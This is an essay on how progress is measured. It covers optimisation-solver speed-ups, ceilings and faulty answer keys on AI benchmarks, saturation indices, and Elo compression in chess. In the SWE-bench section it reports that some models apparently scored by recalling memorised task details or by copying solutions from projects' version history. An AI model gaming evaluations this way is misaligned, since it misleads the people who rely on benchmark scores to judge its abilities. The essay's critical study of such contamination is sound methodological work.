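Dropping easy problems from a test set can raise the measured contribution of algorithms. Suppose that algorithms made no difference to the easy half of the problems and sped up the other half 100-fold. The geometric mean speedup is 10-fold across the full set, but 100-fold if researchers drop the easy half. If hardware contributed a 20-fold speedup, the algorithmic share of the combined speedup, measured on a log scale, rises from 43% to 61%.

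Published speed-ups are also larger on problems that were hard for the older release. Koch and colleagues review an earlier comparison of CPLEX releases from 1997 and 2002. The average speed-up was about 12 over all 758 problems, but 528 over those that took the older release more than 27 hours. A later comparison, covering 2002 to 2012, found a speed-up of 4.7 over all problems and up to 79 over those that were difficult for the older release.

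Part of that contrast may be luck. Reordering a problem's constraints leaves it mathematically unchanged but can greatly alter a solver's running time. When researchers select problems because an old solver was slow on them, they also select some of its unlucky runs. The new solver's runs are not selected this way, so the comparison overstates its advantage. Old solvers are especially prone to this bias because their running times vary more. When Koch and colleagues reordered each problem ten times, they found about twice as much variability in the old group as in the new group running on a single thread.

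There is still good reason to drop easy problems, because a clock that is accurate to a second cannot compare two runs that each take less than a second. Koch and colleagues left out MILPs that the old solvers finished in under ten seconds and the new ones in under one. They also counted every time under one second as one second, which hides progress on the problems solved fastest. Some problems that took the old solvers up to 6,000 seconds are now recorded as one second, and the chart doesn't show how far below that their actual times are.

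Curators also exclude problems that are too hard. According to slides by Koch and colleagues on their comparison, a problem could enter the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set only if at least one current solver could solve it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. The set therefore leaves out problems that solvers still cannot manage after two decades of work. Five problems from the 2003 library remained unsolved in the 2022 comparison, despite a lot of effort. Including more problems like these would lower the average gain.

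### Time limits and penalties

Old solvers can take too long to finish some problems, so researchers set a time limit. When a solver reaches the limit without finishing, they know only that the problem needs more time than that, which statisticians call censoring. Researchers usually record the limit as the running time, which makes the old solver look faster than it was.

*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports a test in which a very slow run was left to finish. Bixby, a co-founder of both CPLEX and Gurobi, ran the first CPLEX release, from 1988, on a production-planning LP with about 1.6 million variables. It took 29.8 days. The 2003 release took 59.1 seconds on the same computer, a speed-up of 43,500 times. If Bixby had stopped the 1988 release at 30,000 seconds, the limit used in the paper's MILP tests, the measured speed-up would have been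 only 508 times (30,000/59.1).

A short time limit can make a comparison almost meaningless. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch compared successive versions of SIP and its successor SCIP on 87 problems and found the oldest version about five times slower than the newest. Their time limit allowed a ratio of roughly five at most, so the oldest version, which solved fewer than 20 of the problems, would have scored little worse if it had solved none.

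Some researchers correct for this with a penalty, counting an unsolved problem as if it took 10 or 100 times the time limit. Koch and colleagues tried several such rules on the MIPLIB 2017 problems. The shares and doubling times below are calculated from their speedup factors, using a hardware speedup of 20× and a period of 19 years.

| Limit | Time recorded for an unsolved problem | Speed-up | Algorithmic share | Doubling time |
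|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | the limit | 37× | 55% | 3.6 years |
| 1 hour | 10 times the limit | 226× | 64% | 2.4 years |
| 24 hours | the limit | 335× | 66% | 2.3 years |
| 1 hour | 100 times the limit | 1,374× | 71% | 1.8 years |
| 24 hours | 10 times the limit | 1,647× | 71% | 1.8 years |
| 24 hours | 100 times the limit | 8,125× | 75% | 1.5 years |

Most of this variation comes from the size of the penalty for unsolved problems. If the old group leaves about two thirds of the problems unsolved, a penalty ten times as large multiplies the geometric mean by 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. The published increase from 1,647 to 8,125 is a factor of 4.9. Such an increase requires no new solver runs and doesn't measure how long the old solvers would have taken.

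The speed-up varies 220-fold across these rules, but the share varies by only 20 percentage points because logarithms compress large factors. The answer to whether algorithms contributed more than hardware is the same in every row, but the rate of progress depends on the rule, with the doubling time varying by a factor of more than two.

Koch and colleagues preferred to report two results separately: a 50-fold speed-up on problems that both the old and new solvers solved, and the 62% of MIPLIB 2017 problems that only the new solvers could solve. This seems right to me because it keeps guesses out of the average, but readers often want a single number.

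Broad summaries can give an even wider range. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the MILP speed-up since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including hardware. The low end matches the 50 × 20, or 1,000, that Koch and colleagues measured. Even their most generous scoring rule gives only 8,125 × 20, or about 160,000, closer to five orders than six.

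### Why the same CPLEX releases gained 68-fold or 29,000-fold

The largest disagreement is over how much CPLEX sped up between 1991 and 2007. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared the first and last releases of that period on 1,734 MILPs and found a geometric mean speed-up of 67.9. Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) reports a speed-up of more than 29,000 for the same releases. Both comparisons used a time limit of 30,000 seconds.

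Bixby ran twelve releases on identical machines and compared each one with the next. For each pair, Bixby took the geometric mean of the speed-ups on the problems that at least one of the two had solved, then multiplied these means across all pairs. Suppose, for example, that there are four releases, each ten times faster than the one before on three problems, so the true gain from first to last is 1,000-fold.

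| Problem | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 s | 100 s | 10 s | 1 s |
| Q | over the limit | 10,000 s | 1,000 s | 100 s |
| R | over the limit | over the limit | over the limit | 10,000 s |

Comparing release 1 directly with release 4 gives speed-ups of 1,000, 300 and 3, with a geometric mean of 97. The chained comparison gives 5.5 × 10 × 6.7, or 367. Both figures are too low, but the chained one is closer to the true speed-up because it leaves out problem R until a release can solve it.

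If a fourth problem is added that no release can solve or speed up, the true average gain over the four problems is 178. The direct comparison falls to 31, while the chain stays at 367 because it never includes the new problem. A chained figure can therefore be too high as well as too low.

If every link used the same problems, the chain would give the same answer as the direct comparison, because the intermediate times would cancel. The gap between 68 and 29,000 must come mainly from the problems that Bixby's method leaves out at each step. The size of the gap fits this explanation. On a logarithmic scale, Lodi's gain is 41% of Bixby's, as expected if the links used about 41% of the problems on average. The share of problems that CPLEX could solve rose from 15% in 1991 to 67% in 2007, and the midpoint is 41%. This comparison assumes that Lodi counted unsolved problems as taking the full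 time limit, and the two test sets were not quite identical.

The choice of method changes both the estimated rate of algorithmic progress and the share of speedup credited to algorithms. Lodi's figure implies that algorithms doubled in speed every 32 months, while Bixby's implies a doubling every 13 months. If machines became 1,600 times faster over those 16 years, as Bixby estimated for 1988 to 2004, the algorithmic share is 36% with Lodi's figure and 58% with Bixby's.

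Hernandez and Brown used the chained record to report a doubling every 13 months over 21 years. They considered this estimate conservative because the time limit makes the early solvers look faster than they were. The limit does lower each individual speed-up, but leaving out problems that neither release solved raises the estimate, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Later estimates extend the same chain. In his 2015 slides, Bixby multiplied the CPLEX gain by 38.6 for Gurobi's releases since 2009 and reached a gain of more than 1.1 million since 1991. According to the slides, a 2015 solver on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a 2015 machine. This implies that machines became roughly 2,750 times faster, and gives an algorithmic share of 64%. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) combines a similar algorithmic gain, 780,000-fold, with a hardware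 gain of 570,000-fold, which lowers the share to 51%. That hardware gain, equivalent to 83% a year over 22 years, is far larger than Bixby's slides imply for the machine that runs the solver.

A chain also dates progress by when companies add ideas to their software rather than when researchers publish them. The biggest step in Bixby's record is a tenfold gain in 1998, when CPLEX's developers added many techniques that researchers had published over the previous thirty years. Until then, commercial solvers had used much the same basic MILP algorithms since the 1970s.

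### The slowdown in linear programming

The LP record is better for detecting a change in the rate of progress, because time limits distort it less. Given enough time and memory, old LP solvers can solve nearly every problem that new ones can. Bixby (2002) credited algorithms and machines with speedups of about three orders of magnitude each in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, and an update extended the record to 2004. The table compares these figures with later ones from Koch and colleagues. Its yearly rates and shares are calculated from the published factors.

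| Period | Algorithms | Hardware | Algorithms per year | Hardware per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2001 | 1,000× | 1,000× | 64% | 64% | 50% |
| 1988–2004 | 3,300× | 1,600× | 66% | 59% | 52% |
| 2001–2020 | 9× | 20× | 12% | 17% | 42% |

Algorithmic progress slowed from a doubling about every 17 months to one every six years. Because hardware slowed as well, algorithms' share of total progress fell only from 50% to 42%, which greatly understates the slowdown. If machines had kept improving by 64% a year after 2001, they would have become about 12,000 times faster by 2020, and the same ninefold gain from algorithms would have made up only 19% of total progress.

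The dates for the table's first row are less certain than they appear. Koch and colleagues give the period as 1987 to 2001, but Bixby illustrated the gain with a model from "10 years ago". A 1,000-fold gain over ten years is a doubling about every year, which would make the later slowdown even sharper. The share would still be 50%, because both factors cover the same period.

Differences in the test sets and solvers are a bigger concern. The figures up to 2004 follow CPLEX from its first release, while Koch and colleagues used the best of several solvers at both the start and end of their period. A first release can be a weak baseline. Bixby describes a 1986 comparison in which LINDO, a solver for personal computers, took 166 times as long as IBM's mainframe solver on a machine only about 15 times slower, so the software accounted for a factor of about 11. If the first CPLEX was equally far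 behind the best mainframe solvers, the state of the art advanced about 300-fold by 2004, or 43% a year, which is still much faster than progress after 2001.

The slowdown may also have begun before 2001. Between 1997 and 2001, CPLEX became only 2.3 times faster on average across 677 LPs, or 23% a year, according to Koch and colleagues. On models with more than 500,000 constraints, it became over 20 times faster, so speed more than doubled every year. Progress had apparently already slowed on typical problems but was still fast on very large ones. Koch and colleagues chose problems that gave existing solvers trouble, which they think favoured the new group, so the ninefold gain more likely understates the slowdown than exaggerates it.

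Lack of interest does not seem to be the cause. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists several Chinese solvers that companies have launched since 2019, including COPT and Alibaba's MindOpt, and some of them rank near the top of public LP and MILP benchmarks. Bixby, writing in 2012, saw essentially no improvement in the standard LP algorithms after 2004. Koch and colleagues add that often no single algorithm had become faster, and that the gain came from having a faster best option for each problem.

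Still, age alone is a poor predictor of further progress. The 3,300-fold gain came after the mid-1980s, when many people thought that LP software had reached its final form after nearly 40 years of work. Karmarkar's 1984 paper on interior methods started the revival, and competition from these methods led developers to improve the simplex method as well. The production-planning model that ran 43,500 times faster was solved with Dantzig's original type of simplex algorithm throughout.

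### Tuning to known test problems

Developers adjust their solvers to do well on the public test libraries. Koch and colleagues report considerable tuning on the 2010 and 2017 versions of MIPLIB and say that it probably leads to an overestimate of progress. The old solvers were not tuned this way because they came out before those libraries existed.

The direction of this bias is clear, but its size is not. The new solvers' average gain looked similar on the 2010 and 2017 problems, but developers had tuned for both sets, so the comparison does little to measure the bias. A better test would use problems that no developer had seen. Koch and colleagues added three such problems, all large energy models, to their LP set, but three are too few to measure an effect.

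If tuning had made the new solvers twice as fast on the test problems as on comparable unseen ones, then by a rough calculation the MILP gain would fall from 50-fold to 25-fold, and algorithms' share from 57% to 52%. The doubling time would lengthen from 3.4 to 4.1 years. Tuning would have to account for a factor of 2.5 for hardware and algorithms to have contributed equally.

Default settings are another source of bias. Koch and colleagues ran every solver with its defaults, and the older ones might have gained more from manual tuning. But newer solvers have more settings to tune, so having experts tune both groups might not narrow the gap between them.

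### Linear programming on graphics processors

Graphics processors now offer a test of whether LP solving can speed up again. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MILP solver that used them. These chips are best at doing many similar calculations at once on dense tables of numbers, while solvers work with tables that are almost entirely zeros. Simplex and barrier methods also solve large systems of linear equations in steps that are hard to divide among thousands of small processors.

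A method called PDLP avoids most of those systems. It keeps a provisional plan and a penalty rate for breaking each constraint. At each step it adjusts the plan to reduce the quantity being minimized plus the penalties, then raises the penalty rates for constraints that the plan still breaks. Both adjustments mainly require multiplying the constraint table by a list of numbers, which a graphics processor can do quickly. Each step makes little progress, so the method needs many, and restarting it at well-chosen moments helps it settle on an answer sooner.

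The first comparisons ran the solvers on different hardware. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) tested a version of PDLP against the commercial solver COPT on 383 LPs derived from MIPLIB 2017 and 49 from a well-known public benchmark. The graphics-processor solvers ran on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and the conventional ones on an AMD Ryzen desktop processor. Such a test can show which combination of solver and hardware is faster, but not how much of the gain comes from each.

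There may be no sensible way to divide a speedup between algorithm and hardware. Suppose that a barrier method takes 100 seconds on either an ordinary processor or a graphics processor, while PDLP takes 200 seconds on the ordinary processor and 10 on the graphics processor. Changing both the algorithm and the chip makes the solver ten times faster. If the algorithm changes first, it doubles the running time, so its share of the speedup on a log scale is −30%. If the chip changes first, it has no effect, and the algorithm's share is 100%. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives 35%, which is not the algorithm's share in either order.

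Comparisons between PDLP versions on the same graphics processor separate software gains from hardware gains. *cuPDLP-C* found a clear advantage over an earlier version written in the Julia programming language, and *cuPDLPx* (2025) credits further gains to improvements in both the algorithm and its implementation. But these gains start from a solver that was only a year or two old, and such early gains would be large on any new task. They can't be added to the long LP record, for which the relevant baseline is the best conventional solver on the same problem, to the same accuracy.

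PDLP usually stops at an approximate solution, while simplex ends at a corner of the feasible region, exact up to rounding. MILP solvers need such a corner to restart quickly after each branch. Software can convert an approximate solution into a corner, but Bixby notes that this conversion is essentially a simplex calculation and runs one step at a time. The conversion could use up much of the time the graphics processor saves.

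Faster LP may therefore help MILP less than one might expect. Hans Mittelmann, who maintains public solver benchmarks, tested SCIP with its usual LP component and with CPLEX's, which was much faster on LP benchmarks. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch report that using CPLEX's made SCIP only about 30% faster on MILPs. Bixby estimated that difficult LPs were the main obstacle in roughly 2% of real-world MILPs. For those problems, and for very large standalone LPs, graphics processors could bring a second revival like the one after 1984. A fair test would run the best conventional and graphics-processor solvers on unseen problems, require the same accuracy from both, and report hardware cost and running time.

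## How score ceilings hide improvement on AI benchmarks

A solver's running time can keep falling as long as programs and machines improve. Most AI benchmarks instead report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which can't exceed 100%. As scores approach this limit, the same improvement in algorithms or computing adds fewer points.

### Where the ceiling lies

In principle the highest score is 100%, but mistakes in the answer key usually make it lower. If 6% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 94%. It could score higher only by giving wrong answers that happen to match the key. (Draws limit scores between strong chess programs in a similar way.)

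Some tasks also involve error that no model can remove. A sentence that begins "She put the book on the" could continue with "table", "shelf" or many other words, so even an ideal model can't predict every word. Scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the compute behind it, often include a constant for this:

error = E + B × C^(−α).

Here C is effective compute, B and α are constants fitted to data, and E is the irreducible error. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches E. If researchers leave out E, compute will seem to lose its effect as models improve.

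People can correct an answer key or write harder questions, but E changes only if the task itself changes.

### Fewer points for the same gain

Suppose that the ceiling is 94% and that every tenfold rise in effective compute halves the distance to it.

| Effective compute | Points below the ceiling | Score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40 | 54% | |
| 10× | 20 | 74% | 20 |
| 100× | 10 | 84% | 10 |
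| 1,000× | 5 | 89% | 5 |
| 10,000× | 2.5 | 91.5% | 2.5 |

If effective compute grows tenfold every year, progress is steady, but the yearly gain in points falls to an eighth of what it was. On a test of 500 questions, the difference between two scores of about 90% has a standard error of roughly 1.9 points if the models' mistakes are independent, so the last gain, of 2.5 points, could easily be due to chance.

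Suppose better algorithms supply the first hundredfold gain and faster hardware the second. Algorithms then add 30 of the 37.5 points, or 80%. If hardware improves first, algorithms add only 7.5 points, or 20%. In both cases, algorithms and hardware each provide a compute-equivalent gain of 100×, so the algorithmic share by that measure is 50%.

Converting points back into compute can make the error enormous. When hardware improves last, a hundredfold increase in compute adds 7.5 points. At that rate, the 30 points from algorithms look like four successive hundredfold increases in compute, or a gain of 100 million times. When hardware improves first, the same method gives algorithms a gain of only about three times.

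The ceiling lowers measured progress from both algorithms and hardware, which alone does not change the share credited to each. The share is mismeasured when algorithms and hardware improve at different times and researchers either count accuracy points or fit a model that leaves out the ceiling. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, later image-recognition networks relied more on extra compute and data than early ones did, so counting accuracy points would tend to overstate the share credited to algorithms.

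Measuring gains in benchmark points can also distort the share credited to algorithms when there is no natural order in which to count algorithms and hardware. Suppose algorithms contribute a 10× gain and hardware a 1,000× gain. The algorithmic share is then 25%, or one of the four factors of ten. In points, algorithms add 20 if they are counted first and 2.5 if they are counted last. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives algorithms 30% of the total points gained.

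### What a logit scale corrects

Researchers often convert scores to logits to reduce the crowding near 100%. The logit of a score p, written as a fraction, is ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 because it halves the remaining errors.

The conversion works well only if the ceiling is actually 100%. The table shows the share of the example's gain attributed to algorithms under different ways of counting.

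| What the researcher counts | Algorithms improve first | Hardware improves first |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 80% | 20% |
| Logit of the score, ceiling ignored | 68% | 32% |
| Logarithm of the error rate, ceiling ignored | 63% | 37% |
| Logit of the score divided by 0.94 | 55% | 45% |
| Logarithm of the distance to the ceiling | 50% | 50% |

The last row is exact only because the example assumes that each tenfold rise in compute halves the distance. On a real benchmark, researchers have to estimate both the ceiling and the shape of the curve, often from the same few scores.

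A logit scale also doesn't correct for uneven difficulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a total score captures everything a benchmark can reveal about an AI's ability, the answers must follow the Rasch model. In the Rasch model, the logit of the probability of a correct answer equals the AI's ability minus the question's difficulty. The logit of the whole score therefore rises in step with ability if every question is equally hard.

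When a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, equal gains in ability may not produce equal gains in logits. Suppose that half the questions have a difficulty of −3 and half have a difficulty of 3. Raising ability from 0 to 1 moves the score from 50% to 55%, or 0.20 logits. Raising it from 3 to 4 moves the score from 75% to 87%, or 0.77 logits, so the second gain looks almost four times as large as the first. Scores level off far below any ceiling when ability is between the difficulty levels of the easy and hard questions.

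Logits magnify chance differences between scores near the ceiling. Going from 498 to 499 correct answers out of 500 raises the logit by 0.70, about as much as going from 90% to 95%, so one lucky guess could look like a tenfold gain in effective compute.

### Floors on very hard benchmarks

A very hard new benchmark has the opposite problem, because early gains add fewer points than later ones. Suppose that every tenfold rise in effective compute doubles the score, from 2.5% to 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The first hundredfold gain adds 7.5 points and the second adds 30. If algorithms improve first, they account for 20% of the points gained, compared with 80% in the example near a ceiling. On a benchmark where scores run from floor to ceiling, the source that improves most while scores are in the middle is credited with the most progress.

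On a test with four options per question, the floor is about 25%, because a model can score that by guessing. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions in this format, appeared in 2023 with a best score of 38.8%. If the scale is adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, that score becomes (38.8 − 25)/75, or 18%. An earlier model could have improved a great deal and still scored close to 25%.

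### How many benchmarks are saturated

In 2022, Ott and colleagues surveyed 3,765 benchmarks for image recognition and language and found that many quickly approached saturation. Akhtar and colleagues point out that the survey did not define saturation quantitatively or analyse its causes.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and are close to the highest that seems achievable. They use "stagnation" for cases where the best models' scores cluster together but may still be far below the ceiling. A later advance can end stagnation. In conference slides with the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation.

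Their index compares the scores of the five best models on a benchmark:

1. Subtract the fifth-best score from the best.
2. Divide the difference by its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary by chance. Call the result R.
3. Calculate exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the scores are tightly clustered and close to 0 when they are far apart.

An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

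| Benchmark | Gap between best and fifth-best | Index |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 points | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 | 0.22 |

Akhtar and colleagues drew benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers and added some widely cited or less common tests. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks in the final set, 29 had high or very high saturation, with 14 of those rated very high.

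That count includes some benchmarks where scores have stagnated below the ceiling, because the index measures only how closely scores cluster. The best models on LiveBench scored about 79%, so there is still plenty of room for improvement unless many of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and describe LiveBench as stagnating.

The count also depends on an unusual standard error, which uses the square root of the number of questions to stop very large tests from dominating. A test with 500 questions therefore counts as having about 22. Counting all 500 would give MATH-500 an index of 0.14, which falls in the low category. Counting every question in full leaves the ranking of the 60 benchmarks much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same category. I'd therefore put more weight on the benchmarks' ranking by saturation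 than on the figure of 29.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those released within the previous two years. This difference was not statistically significant, but in a regression that included many properties at once, age and test-set size had the most consistent effects. Age is still only a rough guide to saturation, since many of the newest benchmarks were already saturated.

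Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. More questions mean a smaller standard error, which raises R and lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. Larger tests do separate models better, but the correlation between test size and saturation is little additional evidence of this.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the best models after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks appeared more saturated, but they were also older on average. Expert questions may simply be harder, which would delay saturation without preventing it.

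Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference. Akhtar and colleagues' paper, which first appeared in February 2026, still counts 52 public and 8 private benchmarks in its conference copy, but the August revision counts 56 and 4. Both versions report 29 saturated benchmarks. With so few private benchmarks, the finding is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

### How many answers are wrong

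Audits of answer keys give a more direct estimate of the ceiling. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, reports removing 5.3% of 69,168 items from the 15 benchmark sets it used. It also cites earlier estimates for English tests. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), a paper on Korean speech tests, reports errors in 5.1% of the answers checked in seven English question sets.

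| Questions | Items with errors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.1% | *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* |
| Ten standard test sets, average | at least 3.3% | earlier estimate in *Jais 3* |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | about 5% | Truong and colleagues |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 6.5% | earlier estimate in *Jais 3* |
| Web Questions (factual questions) | 13.4% | *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* |
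| MedAraBench (Arabic medicine) | 18.2% | *Jais 3* |

These rates aren't strictly comparable because some audits count ambiguous questions and others count only wrong answers. They still show that a single allowance for errors would be wrong for most benchmarks.

A score ceiling can also fall as a benchmark ages. Web Questions has so many errors partly because the right answers to some of its questions change over time. As its answer key becomes less accurate, even a perfect model would score lower.

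*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that people rarely revise answers after release and often build new benchmarks from old ones, mistakes included. A new benchmark may therefore have the same score ceiling as the one it was built from.

Automatic scoring can lower scores even when the answer key is right, by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) tested four models on questions about images and found that strict scoring lowered their results by an average of 2.4 to 9.2 points on three benchmarks. The smallest gaps between models ranked next to each other were 0.3 to 1.4 points.

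Near the ceiling, faulty questions can decide the ranking, because models get almost every sound question right and most of the remaining differences in their scores come from the faulty ones. Truong and colleagues recount that the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last in one comparison on GSM8K, but second after researchers corrected the test.

The effect isn't always so large. *From Small to Large* (2026) used an AI model to audit 612 medical questions, most of which leading models had missed or disagreed about. The model flagged 125 as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or open to another answer. Removing them raised the accuracy of all twelve tested models by two to three points and left their order unchanged, except that two models were no longer tied.

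### Why hard benchmarks collect faulty questions

People who want a hard benchmark often keep only the questions that current models fail. A question with a wrong answer in the key usually passes this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5 of 100 candidate questions have wrong answers in the key and that a model gets 76 of the other 95 right. The filter removes those 76 and keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

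Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, went through a filter of this kind. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question, with AI models as additional evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Many of the revised questions were faulty only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

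About a quarter of the items seem to have had a faulty question or answer, judging by how scores changed after the revisions. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose by 7.8 points on the full set and by 29.9 points on the items whose question or answer had changed. If its other answers stayed the same, the changed items make up 26% of the set (7.8/29.9). Most other models' scores give nearly the same figure. On the original version, models' answers matched the answer key on 8 to 20% of these items, so a perfect model might have scored only about 80%, and less if some of the unsettled questions were also wrong.

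The errors lowered scores long before any model approached that ceiling. When they were corrected, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 24.9% to 36.4%. The range from best to worst narrowed slightly, from 20.5 points to 19.2, whereas it would have widened if the wrong answers had simply compressed the scale. The stronger models had matched more of the faulty answers, perhaps because they had seen those answers during training or were better at guessing what the question's writer had meant.

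### SWE-bench and its replacements

SWE-bench shows how quickly researchers can go through several versions of a benchmark. It was released in 2023. Models must fix real problems in open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the fixes work. In 2024, OpenAI and a group of software engineers selected 500 of the tasks for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). In one task, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned.

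If nobody could solve those 82 tasks, the ceiling would be about 83.6%. The six-point gain would then have closed 69% of the gap to the ceiling, compared with 24% of the gap to 100%. Researchers who overlook the faulty tasks would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, when it might have been fast.

But the six-month gain might also have come partly from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned the name of a required setting from the software's later release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole gain. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. A model that has seen the expected answers can therefore score above the ceiling that a wrong answer key would otherwise set.

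OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too, after an audit for its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* led it to estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives a lower estimate of 15 to 24%, based on a separate audit of the whole set. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

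By late 2026, OpenAI no longer recommended either version for measuring the best coding models. Scores on MATH-500 have reached 99%, which leaves little room to show improvement. Humanity's Last Exam separated the best models well in Akhtar and colleagues' data, but newer models may since have come much closer to its real ceiling.

### How replacing benchmarks affects a long record

Each replacement restarts the early phase, when models gain many points. Suppose again that effective compute grows tenfold every year and that scores start 40 points below the ceiling. If researchers keep the same benchmark for four years, models gain 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points, or 37.5 in total. If researchers switch after two years to a harder benchmark on which the best model again starts 40 points below the ceiling, models gain 20, 10, 20 and 10 points, or 60 in total. The total gain is 60% larger in the second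 case, although effective compute grew 10,000-fold in both.

The timing of benchmark replacements can also change the share of progress credited to algorithms. If algorithms produce the growth in the first and third years and hardware produces it in the other two, algorithms are credited with 40 of the 60 points, or 67%, although their true share is 50%. This pattern is plausible if a new benchmark rewards techniques that researchers can borrow from other tasks. The bias reverses if the new benchmark is so hard that scores start near the floor, because improvements in the first year then barely change the score.

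Filtering out questions that current models can answer makes early progress on a new benchmark look even faster. Suppose a model answers each question in a group correctly half the time, and curators keep only those it fails on one attempt. Its first score on the new benchmark is 0%, but on a second attempt it would score about 50% without any improvement. A different model of equal ability might do just as well. Researchers can avoid this by running the old model again and using the second score as the starting point.

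A record made of several benchmarks also needs a way to connect them, since a one-point gain on one may not represent the same improvement as a one-point gain on another. Researchers can run the same models on both an old and a new benchmark and put the scores on a common scale, provided that some models score well above the floor of the new one and well below the ceiling of the old one. If they wait until the old benchmark is saturated, they will learn little from its scores about how the best models differ.

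Researchers can still use a saturated benchmark to measure efficiency at a fixed score, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet's accuracy. In the example with a ceiling of 94%, an algorithm 100 times more efficient reaches 84% with a hundredth of the computing power, even if it adds little to the top score. This works only if developers don't train their models on the test.

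## What chess ratings show and where they stop measuring progress

Chess has a much longer record than most AI benchmarks. It also doesn't need harder questions as chess programs, called engines, improve, because their opponents improve too. Elo ratings measure an engine's strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match.

### How draws squeeze the Elo scale

A win is worth one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. If an engine's rating is d points above its opponent's, the share of the points it should win is

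expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal ratings predict a score of 50%. A lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%, or ten points for every one that the opponent wins. People who compile rating lists run the formula backwards. They play a match, note the score s and calculate

d = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)).

The difference between two Elo ratings is the logit of the expected score multiplied by a constant. The scale has no fixed top, since a new engine that scored 91% against today's best would get a rating 400 points higher. It also has no natural zero, so each rating list has to tie its ratings to a reference engine or group.

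Draws limit how large a rating difference a match can show. Suppose the stronger engine draws 90 of 100 games and wins the other 10. It gets 45 points from the draws and 10 from the wins, for a score of 55%, which converts to a lead of only 35 rating points.

| Games that end in draws | Highest possible score | Largest rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | no limit |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
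| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. They call this a convincing win, but it converts to a lead of only about 60 rating points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would give a lead of 391 points.

Top engines of similar strength now draw nearly every game when they start from balanced openings and have enough time to think. Even in fast games, the leading engines on the May 2026 blitz list from CCRL (2026), a volunteer engine-testing group, drew roughly 75 to 90% of their games, compared with 46% for all games on the list.

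In the forum thread *The future of computer chess* (2025), John Kominek attributes the shrinking rating gaps between top engines to the limited length of chess games. Once engines make only about one mistake in a thousand moves, most games end before either side makes one. Kominek tested five versions of Stockfish from a particular set of starting positions and found a practical limit near 4,000 on CCRL's rating scale. The limit would be lower with balanced openings and perhaps 4,500 with openings that favour one side.

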